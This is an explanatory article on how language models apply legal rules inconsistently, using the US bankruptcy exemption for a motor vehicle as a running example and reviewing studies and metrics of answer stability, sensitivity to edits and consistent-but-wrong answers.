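# Inconsistent rule application by language models in novel legal situations

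## How a legal rule is applied, and how a language model is asked to do it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them legal questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit or what property a bankrupt person may keep. Many of these questions call for rule application, which means deciding whether the facts meet a rule's conditions and what follows. A model may do this correctly in familiar cases and then treat a new case differently from one that is legally the same. To recognise that failure, a reader needs to know roughly how lawyers apply a rule and how a model produces an answer.

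### The parts of a statute

A statute is a written rule that a legislature has enacted. The running example here is the American rule on what happens to a bankrupt person's car. Someone who files for bankruptcy generally gives up property to pay creditors, but may keep, or "exempt", the kinds of property listed in Title 11, § 522 of the United States Code. Paragraph (d)(2) covers "The debtor's interest, not to exceed $2,400 in value, in one motor vehicle."

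A rule's elements are the conditions that must hold for it to apply. Here, the debtor must be an individual, the debtor must have an interest in the thing, the thing must be a motor vehicle, and the debtor may claim only one. The dollar figure limits how much of the value is protected.

The printed figure is out of date, as a footnote in the Code indicates. Section 104 adjusts the amounts every three years for consumer prices. In *Adjustment of Certain Dollar Amounts Applicable to Bankruptcy Cases* (2025), the Judicial Conference of the United States gave notice that this amount would rise from $4,450 to $5,025 for cases begun on or after April 1, 2025. A debtor who read only the printed paragraph would think the law protected less than half of the current amount.

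Other parts of the section change what the paragraph means or whether it applies at all. Subsection (a) defines "value" as fair market value on the date of filing, and it counts a spouse as a "dependent" whether or not the spouse depends on the debtor, so a definition can override ordinary usage. It doesn't define "motor vehicle". Subsection (b) contains a cross-reference, a passage that sends the reader to another provision. A debtor may use the federal list unless the applicable state law forbids this, in which case a state rule with its own wording and dollar amount covers the debtor's car. Subsection (c) contains exceptions that let creditors holding certain debts, such as those secured by a tax lien with properly filed notice, still collect from property that the debtor has exempted.

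Suppose a debtor owns a car worth $7,000, with no loan against it. Paragraph (d)(2) protects $5,025 and leaves $1,975 exposed. But paragraph (d)(5) lets the debtor protect any property, up to $1,675 plus as much as $15,800 of any unused part of the separate exemption for a home. A debtor who rents and has not used this allowance on other property can therefore keep the whole car. A homeowner who has used up the home exemption has only the $1,675, so $300 stays exposed. Both results are correct, and they differ because of the debtors' housing, which paragraph (d)(2) does not mention.

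### From the issue to the conclusion

American law schools teach students to apply a legal rule in four steps, known as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for testing language models, describes the steps: a lawyer identifies the legal question that the facts raise, recalls the rule that governs it, works out which facts matter under the rule and how they bear on the outcome, and then states the outcome.

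A ruling by the United States Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Georgia, *In the Matter of James Matthews, Kathy Matthews* (2011), follows the sequence almost step by step. The issue was whether a retired couple's John Deere tractor was a motor vehicle under Georgia's exemption statute, which leaves the term undefined. For the rule, the couple pointed to the state's traffic code, which treats nearly every self-propelled vehicle as a motor vehicle. The court preferred the ordinary meaning, which Georgia's supreme court had used in a case about a stolen riding mower: a self-propelled, wheeled vehicle designed or ordinarily used to carry people or goods on roads. The court applied that definition, noting that the tractor could travel short distances on public roads, and had done so, but that its main purpose was farming. It concluded that the tractor was not a motor vehicle, and James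 Matthews lost a claimed exemption of $3,500.

The Georgia court did most of its work in that case in the second step, settling on a wording for the rule. It then applied the rule in one sentence. Many tests of rule application give a model both the facts and the rule, which means the person who wrote the test has already done the part that was hardest for the court.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

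An ordinary car is plainly a "motor vehicle" under the rule, and a sofa plainly is not. An electric cargo bicycle is harder to classify. It has wheels and a motor and carries children and groceries along public roads, but the rider also pedals, and most people would call it a bicycle.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why general words work this way in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that people can express rules in general words only if each word has some standard instance that nobody doubts it covers. This "core of settled meaning" is surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard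 instance and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Deduction cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because the doubt is about whether the word covers the facts. Somebody has to decide, and the reasons can be good without being logically conclusive.

Hart meant the example both to defend the core and to admit the penumbra. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), he thought the American legal realists had spent so long on difficult appeals that they badly underestimated how often a rule gives a plain answer. (The legal theorist Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose, and asked about a working military truck that patriots mount in the park as a war memorial.) The realists' skewed sample matters for language models too, because published court opinions come mostly from disputes. The text from which a model learns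 about motor vehicles in bankruptcy therefore probably contains a lot about snowmobiles and relatively little about cars that nobody argued over.

In *In Re Semrau*, Bucki (1995) refused to let a New York couple exempt two snowmobiles as motor vehicles. The couple argued that a snowmobile is a vehicle with a motor. Judge Bucki found that some New York statutes include snowmobiles in "motor vehicle" and others exclude them, so the judge considered the exemption's purpose, which was to protect basic travel to work and in daily life. The couple used the snowmobiles only for recreation. The judge accepted that debtors had also exempted cars used only for recreation, because cars are "manifestly included" in the term. The decision illustrates Hart's distinction, since the judge considered purpose only for the machine whose classification was uncertain.

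In 2022, an Oklahoma bankruptcy judge allowed an unemployed man to exempt a 17-year-old golf cart that was his only means of transport, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's case note *Retirees Breathe a Sigh of Relief*. Courts have disagreed about all-terrain vehicles. An Arizona court's *Order Overruling Trustee's Objection to Exempt Motor Vehicle* allowed the exemption, while the Idaho bankruptcy court's *In re Brittany Nicole Williams* lists earlier Idaho rulings that refused it for all-terrain vehicles, a dirt bike and a mountain bike.

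These courts were applying state exemptions, so their rulings don't settle what "motor vehicle" means in the federal paragraph, and a lawyer could argue either way. The federal law that comes closest to the cargo bicycle doesn't settle it either. *107th Congress Public Law 319* (2002) provided that a low-speed electric bicycle is not a motor vehicle, but only for the purposes of vehicle safety standards, and the Arizona court doubted that judges should borrow definitions from statutes with other purposes.

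Whether the cargo bicycle is a motor vehicle under the federal paragraph is therefore an open question, meaning a legal question on which competent lawyers can reasonably reach different answers. The question about the ordinary car is determinate, meaning that the rule and the facts give it one correct answer. This distinction has little to do with difficulty, since the calculation for the $7,000 car takes several steps and two cross-references but is still determinate. A question can also be open in one place and settled in another. The United States Bankruptcy Court, District of Idaho, takes its meaning of "motor vehicle" from a state definition that excludes electric-assisted bicycles by name, so a bicycle of that kind is not a motor vehicle there.

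Researchers who test models mostly use determinate questions, because the answers can be marked right or wrong. Guha and colleagues restricted *LegalBench* to such questions and warned that it does not help evaluate legal reasoning where "reasonable minds may differ". High scores on such a test therefore don't show how a model handles a case like the cargo bicycle.

### Why like cases need like answers

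The principle of precedent requires courts in the United States to follow the reasoning of earlier decisions. Part of the justification is fairness. If two debtors are alike in every respect that the rule makes relevant, there is no reason for one to keep a vehicle and the other to lose it. Courts can decide the Oklahoma golf cart and New York snowmobile cases differently without being inconsistent, because the golf cart's owner had no other transport and the couple with the snowmobiles had a car. A difference in the vehicles' colour or the debtors' names would not justify different outcomes.

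For people who take legal advice, the matter is more practical, because they act on it long before any judge sees the case, and usually no judge ever does. Under section 522(l), a debtor files a list of the property he or she claims as exempt, and everything on it is exempt unless somebody objects. Suppose two homeowners have used up their home exemptions and each owns a cargo bicycle worth $4,000. An adviser tells one that the bicycle is arguably a motor vehicle and worth claiming, and tells the other that it is not a motor vehicle. The first may keep the whole bicycle because nobody objects. The second never makes the claim, falls back on the $1,675 exemption for any property and any other exemption that might fit, and has no way of finding out that a neighbour heard the opposite. Either piece of advice might be defensible alone, but an adviser who gives both has let something other than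 the law decide what each homeowner is told.

### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. The training text normally includes statutes, court opinions and commentary, some of it obsolete. For example, all three figures for the vehicle exemption, $2,400, $4,450 and $5,025, are in public documents.

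The user then supplies a prompt, the text to which the model responds. If the prompt contains only a question, the model has to recall the rule, but a prompt may also include the rule. One *LegalBench* prompt contains the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods while the common law governs contracts for real estate and services, a description of a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the question of which body of law governs. Prompts can also include a few solved examples. In an earlier paper on the same project, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) stressed how new it was that a user could direct a program to an unfamiliar legal task with instructions and a handful of examples, without retraining it.

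The model writes its reply one piece of text at a time. It scores every possible next piece, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program divides each score by the temperature T, so a piece with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the only candidates are "yes" and "no", and "yes" scores one point higher. The model answers "yes" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 1, about 27 of every 100 debtors who asked the identical question would get the answer "no".

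Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many current ones do so without being asked. In the 2022 tests, Guha and colleagues found that prompting for these steps substantially improved results. But the steps are generated text like the rest of the output, and an early error can carry through to the conclusion.

### Resemblance in place of the rule

A model may correctly answer that the car is exempt because it checked the rule's elements against the facts, or because the question resembled many others in its training text where the answer was yes. Both methods give the same answer for ordinary cars, so a correct answer in those cases doesn't show which one the model used.

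*LegalBench* graded explanations separately from outcomes. An explanation of the bike sale that only restates the rule and gives the right result counts as correct but as containing no analysis. To count as analysis, it must also say that a bike is a good. In the 2022 tests, even when a model did well at naming outcomes, its explanations on the same task were almost always significantly worse. The five models tested, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and three of AI21's Jurassic-1, are many generations out of date, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current systems. The results do show that a model can score well on outcomes while reasoning poorly.

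Lawyers also reason from resemblance. Hart quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin on the "competition of opposite analogies." A new case may resemble cases where courts have applied a rule in some respects, and cases where they have declined to apply it in others. A lawyer arguing about the cargo bicycle would compare it with the golf cart and the snowmobile, but would have to say which similarities matter under the rule, and drop the comparison when the rule's terms settle the point.

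If Congress added a definition to section 522 that made any bicycle with an electric motor a "motor vehicle", the cargo bicycle would become as easy a case as the car. A model that applies the rule's conditions would change its answer to yes, but a model that relies on resemblance might still answer no, because so much writing treats bicycles and motor vehicles as different things.

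## What counts as a new situation and as inconsistency

A legal situation can be new because the rule is new or because the facts are. An amendment that classified every electric bicycle as a "motor vehicle" would require a model to apply a new rule to a familiar machine, while a newly invented machine would require it to apply the existing rule to unfamiliar facts. Researchers describe both as novel, but a model could pass one test and fail the other, so a score on "novel" cases means little unless the reader knows what was new about them.

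### Four ways for a legal question to be new

A case can involve new facts and still have a clear legal answer. Suppose a debtor owns a car with a 3D-printed body. Bankruptcy courts have probably written very little about such cars. But the car has a motor and carries people on roads, and paragraph (d)(2) does not depend on how a vehicle is made, so it is as plainly a motor vehicle as any other car. A model that protects an ordinary car but not the printed one has treated two legally identical cases differently.

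Other new facts, such as the electric cargo bicycle, raise an open question. A tester can still check whether the model gives two owners of the same bicycle the same answer and describes the point as arguable.

With the imaginary amendment, the rule is unfamiliar, and it conflicts with most of the text about bicycles in a model's training data. Real rules can also be unfamiliar, either because few states have adopted them or because they are recent. For example, the $5,025 limit was absent from the training data of every model whose training ended before the government published it.

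Finally, a situation can combine familiar steps in a longer or new way. Suppose a debtor's car is worth $9,000, with $1,500 still owing on it, and the debtor has used all but $600 of the home exemption. The debtor's interest in the car is $7,500. Paragraph (d)(2) protects $5,025 of it, leaving $2,475. Paragraph (d)(5) protects another $1,675 plus the unused $600, or $2,275 in total, which leaves $200 unprotected. Each step is familiar, but a model that can do each one may still make mistakes when it has to combine them.

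*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) describes this kind of length by width and depth, for statutes that consist only of definitions. Width is the number of things each defined term covers, and depth is the longest chain of definitions a reader may have to follow. If "conveyance" means a car or a cycle, "car" means a sedan or a van, and "cycle" means a bicycle or a tricycle, the statute is two wide and two deep. Many sections of the United States Code go five levels down.

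A real question is often new in several of these ways at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which kind of novelty caused it.

### Why outsiders cannot measure novelty directly

How new a question is to a model depends on the model's training text, which outsiders cannot inspect if the developer keeps it private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of how much developers disclose, found that companies revealed least about their training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may be due to new indicators and companies in the index, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also describes the industry as "systemically opaque" about training data.

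*Place Matters* (2025) compared how often models make up law when people ask about different jurisdictions. One plausible explanation for the differences is that larger jurisdictions supply more training text, but the researchers could not confirm this because they had no access to the closed models' training data.

Asking the model doesn't settle whether it has seen a law before, either. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme showed the long-outdated GPT-3 the text of 530 sections of the United States Code and asked where each came from. It named the right title, a broad division of the Code, for 63% of them and the exact section for 13%. It exactly placed eight of the nine tax provisions behind SARA, an existing test of statutory reasoning, which suggests it had seen those provisions often. But when the researchers gave it section numbers and asked for the text, it never recited a section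 exactly. When they asked what SARA was, it described a multiple-choice exam for law students that, as far as they knew, doesn't exist. The researchers wrote that they knew of no way to work out how much this patchy knowledge affected GPT-3's score on SARA.

Someone with a complete copy of the training text would still have to decide what counts as close to a given question. An article about 3D-printed guns is fairly close in wording to the question about the 3D-printed car, but rulings on ordinary cars are the closest in legal structure.

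### What researchers use as proxies

Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are observable features that should correlate with novelty. Four are common in legal tests.

The strictest proxy for a new situation is a statute with invented words. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes about things that don't exist. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and further subsections define those two terms in the same way. The researchers then tell the model that Alexis is a "portle" and ask whether a particular subsection applies to her. A newly generated statute can't be in any model's training data, and the program can produce more whenever the old ones end up online. The numbered layout and the phrase "the term means" are still familiar, though. And because the made-up words have no ordinary meaning, they can't raise the kind of doubt that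 the cargo bicycle does, so this proxy works only for determinate questions.

Changing the names is much weaker. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, did this to questions they drew from published appeals decisions, because the models had almost certainly read the originals. New names make it harder to look a case up in memory, but the dispute, the arguments and the rule remain those of the published case. (The models' answers did match the courts' decisions only about half the time, which suggests that they were not simply recalling who won.)

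Researchers can also write cases after the training cut-off, the date at which a model's training text ends. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote new cases to match short ones that had been online for some time. In one old case, a blind man brings his guide dog into a restaurant with the sign "No Dogs Permitted". In its new counterpart, a man with a disability brings a service dog into a restaurant where "Dogs are forbidden". The four models in that experiment had cut-offs no later than May 2024, and the new cases weren't online until after that, so no model could have memorised their wording.

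The situation, however, is almost the same in both versions. Another of the four scenarios is a rule against vehicles in a park, which legal philosophers have been arguing about since Hart. The design therefore provides good evidence against word-for-word recall, but weaker evidence of how models handle facts of a really new kind. The evidence against recall also weakens once the cases are published. When Nunes and colleagues ran a follow-up with newer models, the cases were already on the internet, and they acknowledged that they could no longer guarantee the cases were new to the models.

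The remaining proxy is how common a rule is. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker compared majority rules (adopted by most US states), minority rules (adopted by few) and hypothetical rules (adopted by none). They covered damages, hearsay and non-compete agreements, and for each they wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts in which switching the rule changes the outcome. Only the rule changes, while the facts and instructions stay the same, so a difference in scores can't come from some facts being harder than others.

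But the number of states that follow a rule only loosely measures how much text there is about it. A rule that only one very large state follows could fill more pages than a rule shared by ten small ones, and by the reasoning in *Place Matters* it probably would. Prevalence may also reflect more than how familiar the models are with a rule. The models did worst on minority rules and better on hypothetical ones, and Doyle and Tucker suggest that a more common, opposing rule may interfere with an uncommon one.

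Using invented words guarantees that a rule is new to the model, but it removes the ordinary language that most legal disputes are about. Rare rules and cases written after the model's training cutoff keep that language, though with a weaker guarantee that they are new. A finding that holds with both approaches deserves more trust than one that holds with only one.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

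The simplest inconsistency is a different answer when someone repeats the identical question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure it with stability:

stability = calls that return the most frequent answer ÷ all calls

If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 calls and the other in 6, its stability on that question is 70%. With two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%. Stability differs from confidence, which is how sure a model is of a single answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if they observe stability below 100%, and that label depends on how many times they ask. A model that gives the rarer answer 3% of the time has only about a 46% chance of giving it at least once in 20 calls (1 − 0.97^20), so 20 matching answers don't prove that the next user will get the same one.

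A model can also be inconsistent by changing its answer because of an irrelevant detail, or by keeping its answer when a decisive fact changes. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which presents and tests a system for Chinese criminal law, gives a formula for each. In these formulas, f(x) is the model's answer to a case x, and f(x′) is its answer to the same case after one edit.

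invariance = share of irrelevant edits for which f(x′) = f(x)

change alignment = share of decisive edits for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The idea was used in software engineering before it was used in law. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted it into a general method for testing language software. In some of its tests, an edit to the input must leave the answer unchanged, and in others it must move the answer in a stated direction. These tests take little work to write because the tester needn't know the right answer, only whether the edit should make a difference. Nunes and colleagues hold that competence with a rule requires both ignoring differences that don't matter and responding to those that do.

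Deciding which edits are relevant takes legal knowledge. Chen and colleagues count a defendant's gender and wealth as irrelevant, and count intent, self-defence and the amount of money involved as decisive, which few lawyers would dispute. The sorting is harder in bankruptcy. Under paragraph (d)(5), whether a debtor rents or owns a home can decide whether the whole car is protected, though the two seem unrelated. The debtor's journey to work is irrelevant if the vehicle is a car, because cars are plainly covered, but a judge who reasoned as Judge Bucki did about the snowmobiles would want to know about it if the vehicle were a cargo bicycle. On an open question, then, an answer that changes after a small edit may reflect good legal reasoning.

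The wording of the question is another detail, and it should almost never matter. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes to test whether a model's reading of a contract changes when the question is worded differently.

A model may also read a rule differently alone and among other rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied models that judge whether a piece of conduct breaks any rule in a set. They score each verdict as 1 for "yes", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no". Breaking one rule means breaking the set, so the verdict on the whole set should equal the highest of the verdicts on the single rules. Multi-rule inconsistency is the case where it doesn't:

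verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

Suppose a debtor's filing claims two cars under the vehicle exemption. Given only the one-vehicle limit, a model reports a violation, which scores 1. Given all of section 522, the same model reports no violation, which scores 0. Liao and colleagues also track "flips", where the verdict on a particular rule changes between the two settings. The overall verdict can hide a flip. If the filing also broke another rule and the model detected that, it would still answer "yes" for the whole set despite missing the breach of the one-vehicle limit.

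Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a neighbouring provision can properly change what a rule means. To allow for this, Liao and colleagues include with each single rule any other rules it refers to by name and the general rules for reading the set. The remaining influence of other rules is mostly not written into the text.

Lastly, different models can disagree with each other, even if each is consistent with itself. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure this by counting how often each pair of models favours the same party. If two models disagree on a question with a determinate answer, at least one is wrong. On an open question, their disagreement may be no worse than a split among judges, although people who use different chatbots will still get different advice about the same situation.

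### A worked example

The table below is invented. A debtor owns a blue car worth $4,000 with no loan on it, and has used up every other exemption that might help. The question is how much of the car's value the vehicle exemption protects, and the possible answers are "fully", "partly" and "not protected". A tester gives an imaginary model the original case and six edited versions, ten times each.

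| Version of the case | Type of edit | Correct answer | Model's most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | fully | fully (10 of 10) |
| The car is red | irrelevant | fully | fully (9 of 10) |
| The debtor has another name | irrelevant | fully | fully (10 of 10) |
| The facts come in another order | irrelevant | fully | partly (6 of 10) |
| The car is worth $7,000 | decisive | partly | not protected (8 of 10) |
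| The debtor has already claimed another car | decisive | not protected | not protected (10 of 10) |
| The debtor is a company | decisive | not protected | fully (7 of 10) |

Stability on the seven versions is 100%, 90%, 100%, 60%, 80%, 100% and 70%, an average of about 86%. The other two measures use the most frequent answer to each version as the model's answer. That answer stays at "fully" after two of the three irrelevant edits, so invariance is 67%. It changes from "fully" after two of the three decisive edits, so change alignment is also 67%.

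Using the most frequent answer matters because a model's answer can vary between identical calls. Suppose the model answers "not protected" 80% of the time and "partly" 20% of the time about the $7,000 car. Two identical calls would then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A tester who called the model once per version could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of an edit.

A program that prints "not protected" whatever the user types would score 100% on both stability and invariance. Only its change alignment score, 0%, would show that it ignores the input. A study that reported only stability and invariance would rank this program above the imaginary model and above any real model that scored below 100% on either measure.

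Change alignment can also count a wrong answer as a success. In the $7,000 car example, the edit should change the answer from "fully" to "partly" protected, since $1,975 of the value is now unprotected. The model instead answers "not protected", which would lead the debtor to give up $5,025 of protection, yet this counts as a success because the answer changed. Chen and colleagues' starting principle is stricter than their formula because it requires the new correct answer, and they score exact correctness on the edited case separately. By that measure, the imaginary model gets one of the three decisive edits right.

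The program that always prints "not protected" gets two out of three, because that happens to be the correct answer for the second car and for the company. Correctness on the edited case therefore isn't enough alone either. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) offers a repair, which is to give credit only when a model is right about every case in a group of near-identical ones. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) expresses this as a score:

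contrast-set consistency = groups with every case correct ÷ all groups

If each group consists of the original and one decisive edit, the imaginary model scores one out of three, for the group in which the edit gives the debtor a second car. The program scores zero because it gets the original wrong.

### Consistent and wrong

For determinate questions, accurate answers to the same prompt will agree, but answers that agree may all be inaccurate, as *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) points out. Two conflicting answers to such a question prove that at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which, so consistency tests are useful when there is no answer key.

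Experiments can measure how often models are consistently wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on finance questions. They reworded each question, reordered its options or changed it in other ways, then sorted 23,170 results by whether the original answer was correct and whether the answers were highly consistent across versions.

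| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 |

About 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But because most answers were highly consistent, they still accounted for 60% of all errors, so discarding the less consistent answers would have left most of the errors in place. In 78% of the highly consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues note that the proportions may differ in law.

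*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several small models on clinical questions, using five styles of prompt. Gemma 2, a Google model since replaced by Gemma 4, was the most consistent but the least accurate, answering between 33% and 43.5% of questions correctly. On one set of 200 questions, it chose the same wrong option in all five styles for 77 of them.

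The relationship between consistency and accuracy seems to depend on model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared the two across reworded questions and found a negative correlation among smaller models (−0.51) but a positive one among larger models (0.79). A high consistency score is therefore better evidence of accuracy in a large model than in a small one.

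An open legal question has no correct answer to compare a model's answers with, so evaluation has to rely more on consistency. But a consistent model can still give bad advice. If it told every owner of a cargo bicycle, without qualification, that the bicycle is not a motor vehicle, the owners would never learn that they had an arguable claim.

Checking one model's answer against a second model's helps less than it appears to. The two models that Zhang and colleagues tested were both consistently wrong on the same item 159 times, compared with about 45 times if their errors had been independent. If a debtor asks two chatbots whether they can keep their car and gets the same answer from both, both may be wrong.

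## Different answers to the same legal question

Someone who asks a model whether a cargo bicycle is a motor vehicle usually asks only once, so they don't learn whether the model would answer differently if asked again. Researchers can check by sending the same question many times.

### Five hundred split decisions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wanted questions that divide good lawyers, so they started from 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge dissented. They left out very short cases, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out lawsuits based on state law, because it differs between states.

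OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. The researchers told it to present both sides with equal strength, change the names of people and organisations, and give no hint of who had won. The questions averaged 665 words and asked which party should prevail.

The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, for a total of 10,000 calls per model. They set the temperature to 0 and adjusted the other available settings to reduce randomness. They had the models reason step by step, then asked for the winner's name in a second prompt. Newer models have long since replaced all three.

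| Model | Questions that drew both verdicts | Share of the 500 (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% (±2.7) |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% (±4.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% (±4.4) |

A question counts as unstable here if even one call in 20 gave the opposite answer, so the risk that two people get opposite answers varies widely among unstable questions. If a model's stability on the cargo bicycle question is 70%, two owners who ask it independently will get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3, since either owner could get the less common answer). The risk is 9.5% at 95% stability, which is one stray answer in 20, and 50% at 50% stability.

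Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had stability just under 100%. Claude 3.5 had fewer unstable questions, and they did not cluster near 100%. Disagreement would have been highest if every unstable question had split evenly. In that case, two people asking the same randomly chosen question would have received opposite verdicts about 5% of the time from Claude 3.5, 22% from GPT-4o and 25% from Gemini 1.5.

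The researchers tested o1 separately because OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1, which should cause some variation. On 50 of the questions, o1 gave both verdicts for 14 (28%, plus or minus 12 points). It was probably steadier than GPT-4o despite the higher temperature. They suggest that its longer reasoning may have helped, but they couldn't test this on a closed model.

The three main models were mostly unstable on different questions. If their instability had been independent, all three would have been unstable on about 11.5 questions (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). They were all unstable on 24, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Only Gemini 1.5 was less stable on longer questions, and the effect was small.

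A legal expert then read pairs of opposing answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. Within each pair, the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. In one free-speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial activity went further than necessary. All three models found that it did in some runs and struck it down, but upheld it in others.

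### Why identical calls differ

Identical prompts can produce different replies even at temperature 0, where the program should always pick the highest-scoring piece of text, because the scores can change slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

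Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list several reasons the order or rounding of calculations might vary between calls. A provider may send two calls to different hardware, or divide the work among processors whose loads keep changing. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right for the commercial models. *STALE* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, adds batching as a possible cause.

In batching, a server processes several users' requests together. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that common software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. They sent an open-weight Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts.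 When they replaced the software with routines that keep the order fixed for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied words comes next, and the model then builds on that word. *Generative Misinterpretation*, a critique by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, examines how much such a change can affect an answer. Judge Kevin Newsom had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualifies, and got a yes. When the three law professors put the same two questions to GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, they got a no.

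The wording of the first answer influenced the second. When GPT-3.5 used the phrase "ordinary meaning" in its definition, the ratio of yes to no on the trampoline fell by 29.8%. When it ended its list of examples with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio rose by 71.4%. No lawyer would think that either choice of words bears on trampolines. The variation here came from ordinary sampling, but a rounding difference at temperature 0 could also change the wording of an answer and so affect what follows.

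Providers may also change the model behind a name over weeks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. Several of its other results did not repeat six weeks later with the same prompt and software.

Lowering the temperature removes less of the variation than a user might expect. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model since superseded, on 100 contested rule-based cases, 1,000 times each at four temperatures. The study's measure of variation between runs rose only from 0.18 at temperature 0.1 to 0.22 at temperature 1. The model varied most in the rules it cited on largely the same cases at both temperatures. For a given model, much of the instability therefore seems to come from the case itself, probably because the model scores the competing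 answers almost equally.

### Later models and questions with set answers

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, come closest to rerunning the 500-question study on later models. They used 15 split decisions, five each from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. When they gave models only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned its most common verdict 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. Two small models, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning and Magistral Small, did so 72% and 71% of the time. Newer releases have replaced the three large models too.

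These averages can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, which measure the share of questions on which a model's answers varied. Claude 3.5's answers varied on 10.6% of questions, so its average stability would be at least 94.7%, the figure if its answers to all of those questions split evenly. Sonnet 4.5's 97% may therefore be no improvement, and the two studies also used different cases and prompts. The same calculation gives GPT-4o a minimum of 78.5%, so GPT-5.1 may have improved on it, but the figures don't prove it.

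Split decisions involve open legal questions, so they can't show whether a model also answers inconsistently when the law gives one answer. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, using multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam and puzzles about logic and probability. They ran six trials over 30 days and asked every question twice in each trial, collecting 12 responses per question from each model.

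In one question, the police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they might find firearms, and she fetches a pistol. GPT-4 first answered, correctly, that the court should not dismiss the charge, because a private citizen had obtained the gun. On its second attempt, it answered that the court should dismiss the charge, because the aunt had acted as an agent of the police. It explained both answers fluently. The paper also tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Gemini 1.5, Mistral and a version of Llama that it identifies as both 2 and 3.2. None of the models was perfectly consistent across the tests.

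Alsagheer and colleagues left every model at its default settings, so their results combine ordinary sampling variation with the effects of any changes the providers made during the month. The study is therefore a fair picture of what users of those models experienced, but a poor guide to how stable the models could be. They also report low scores on a second measure, which compares a model's behaviour across different questions in the same field. Those scores are harder to interpret because different bar questions have different correct answers.

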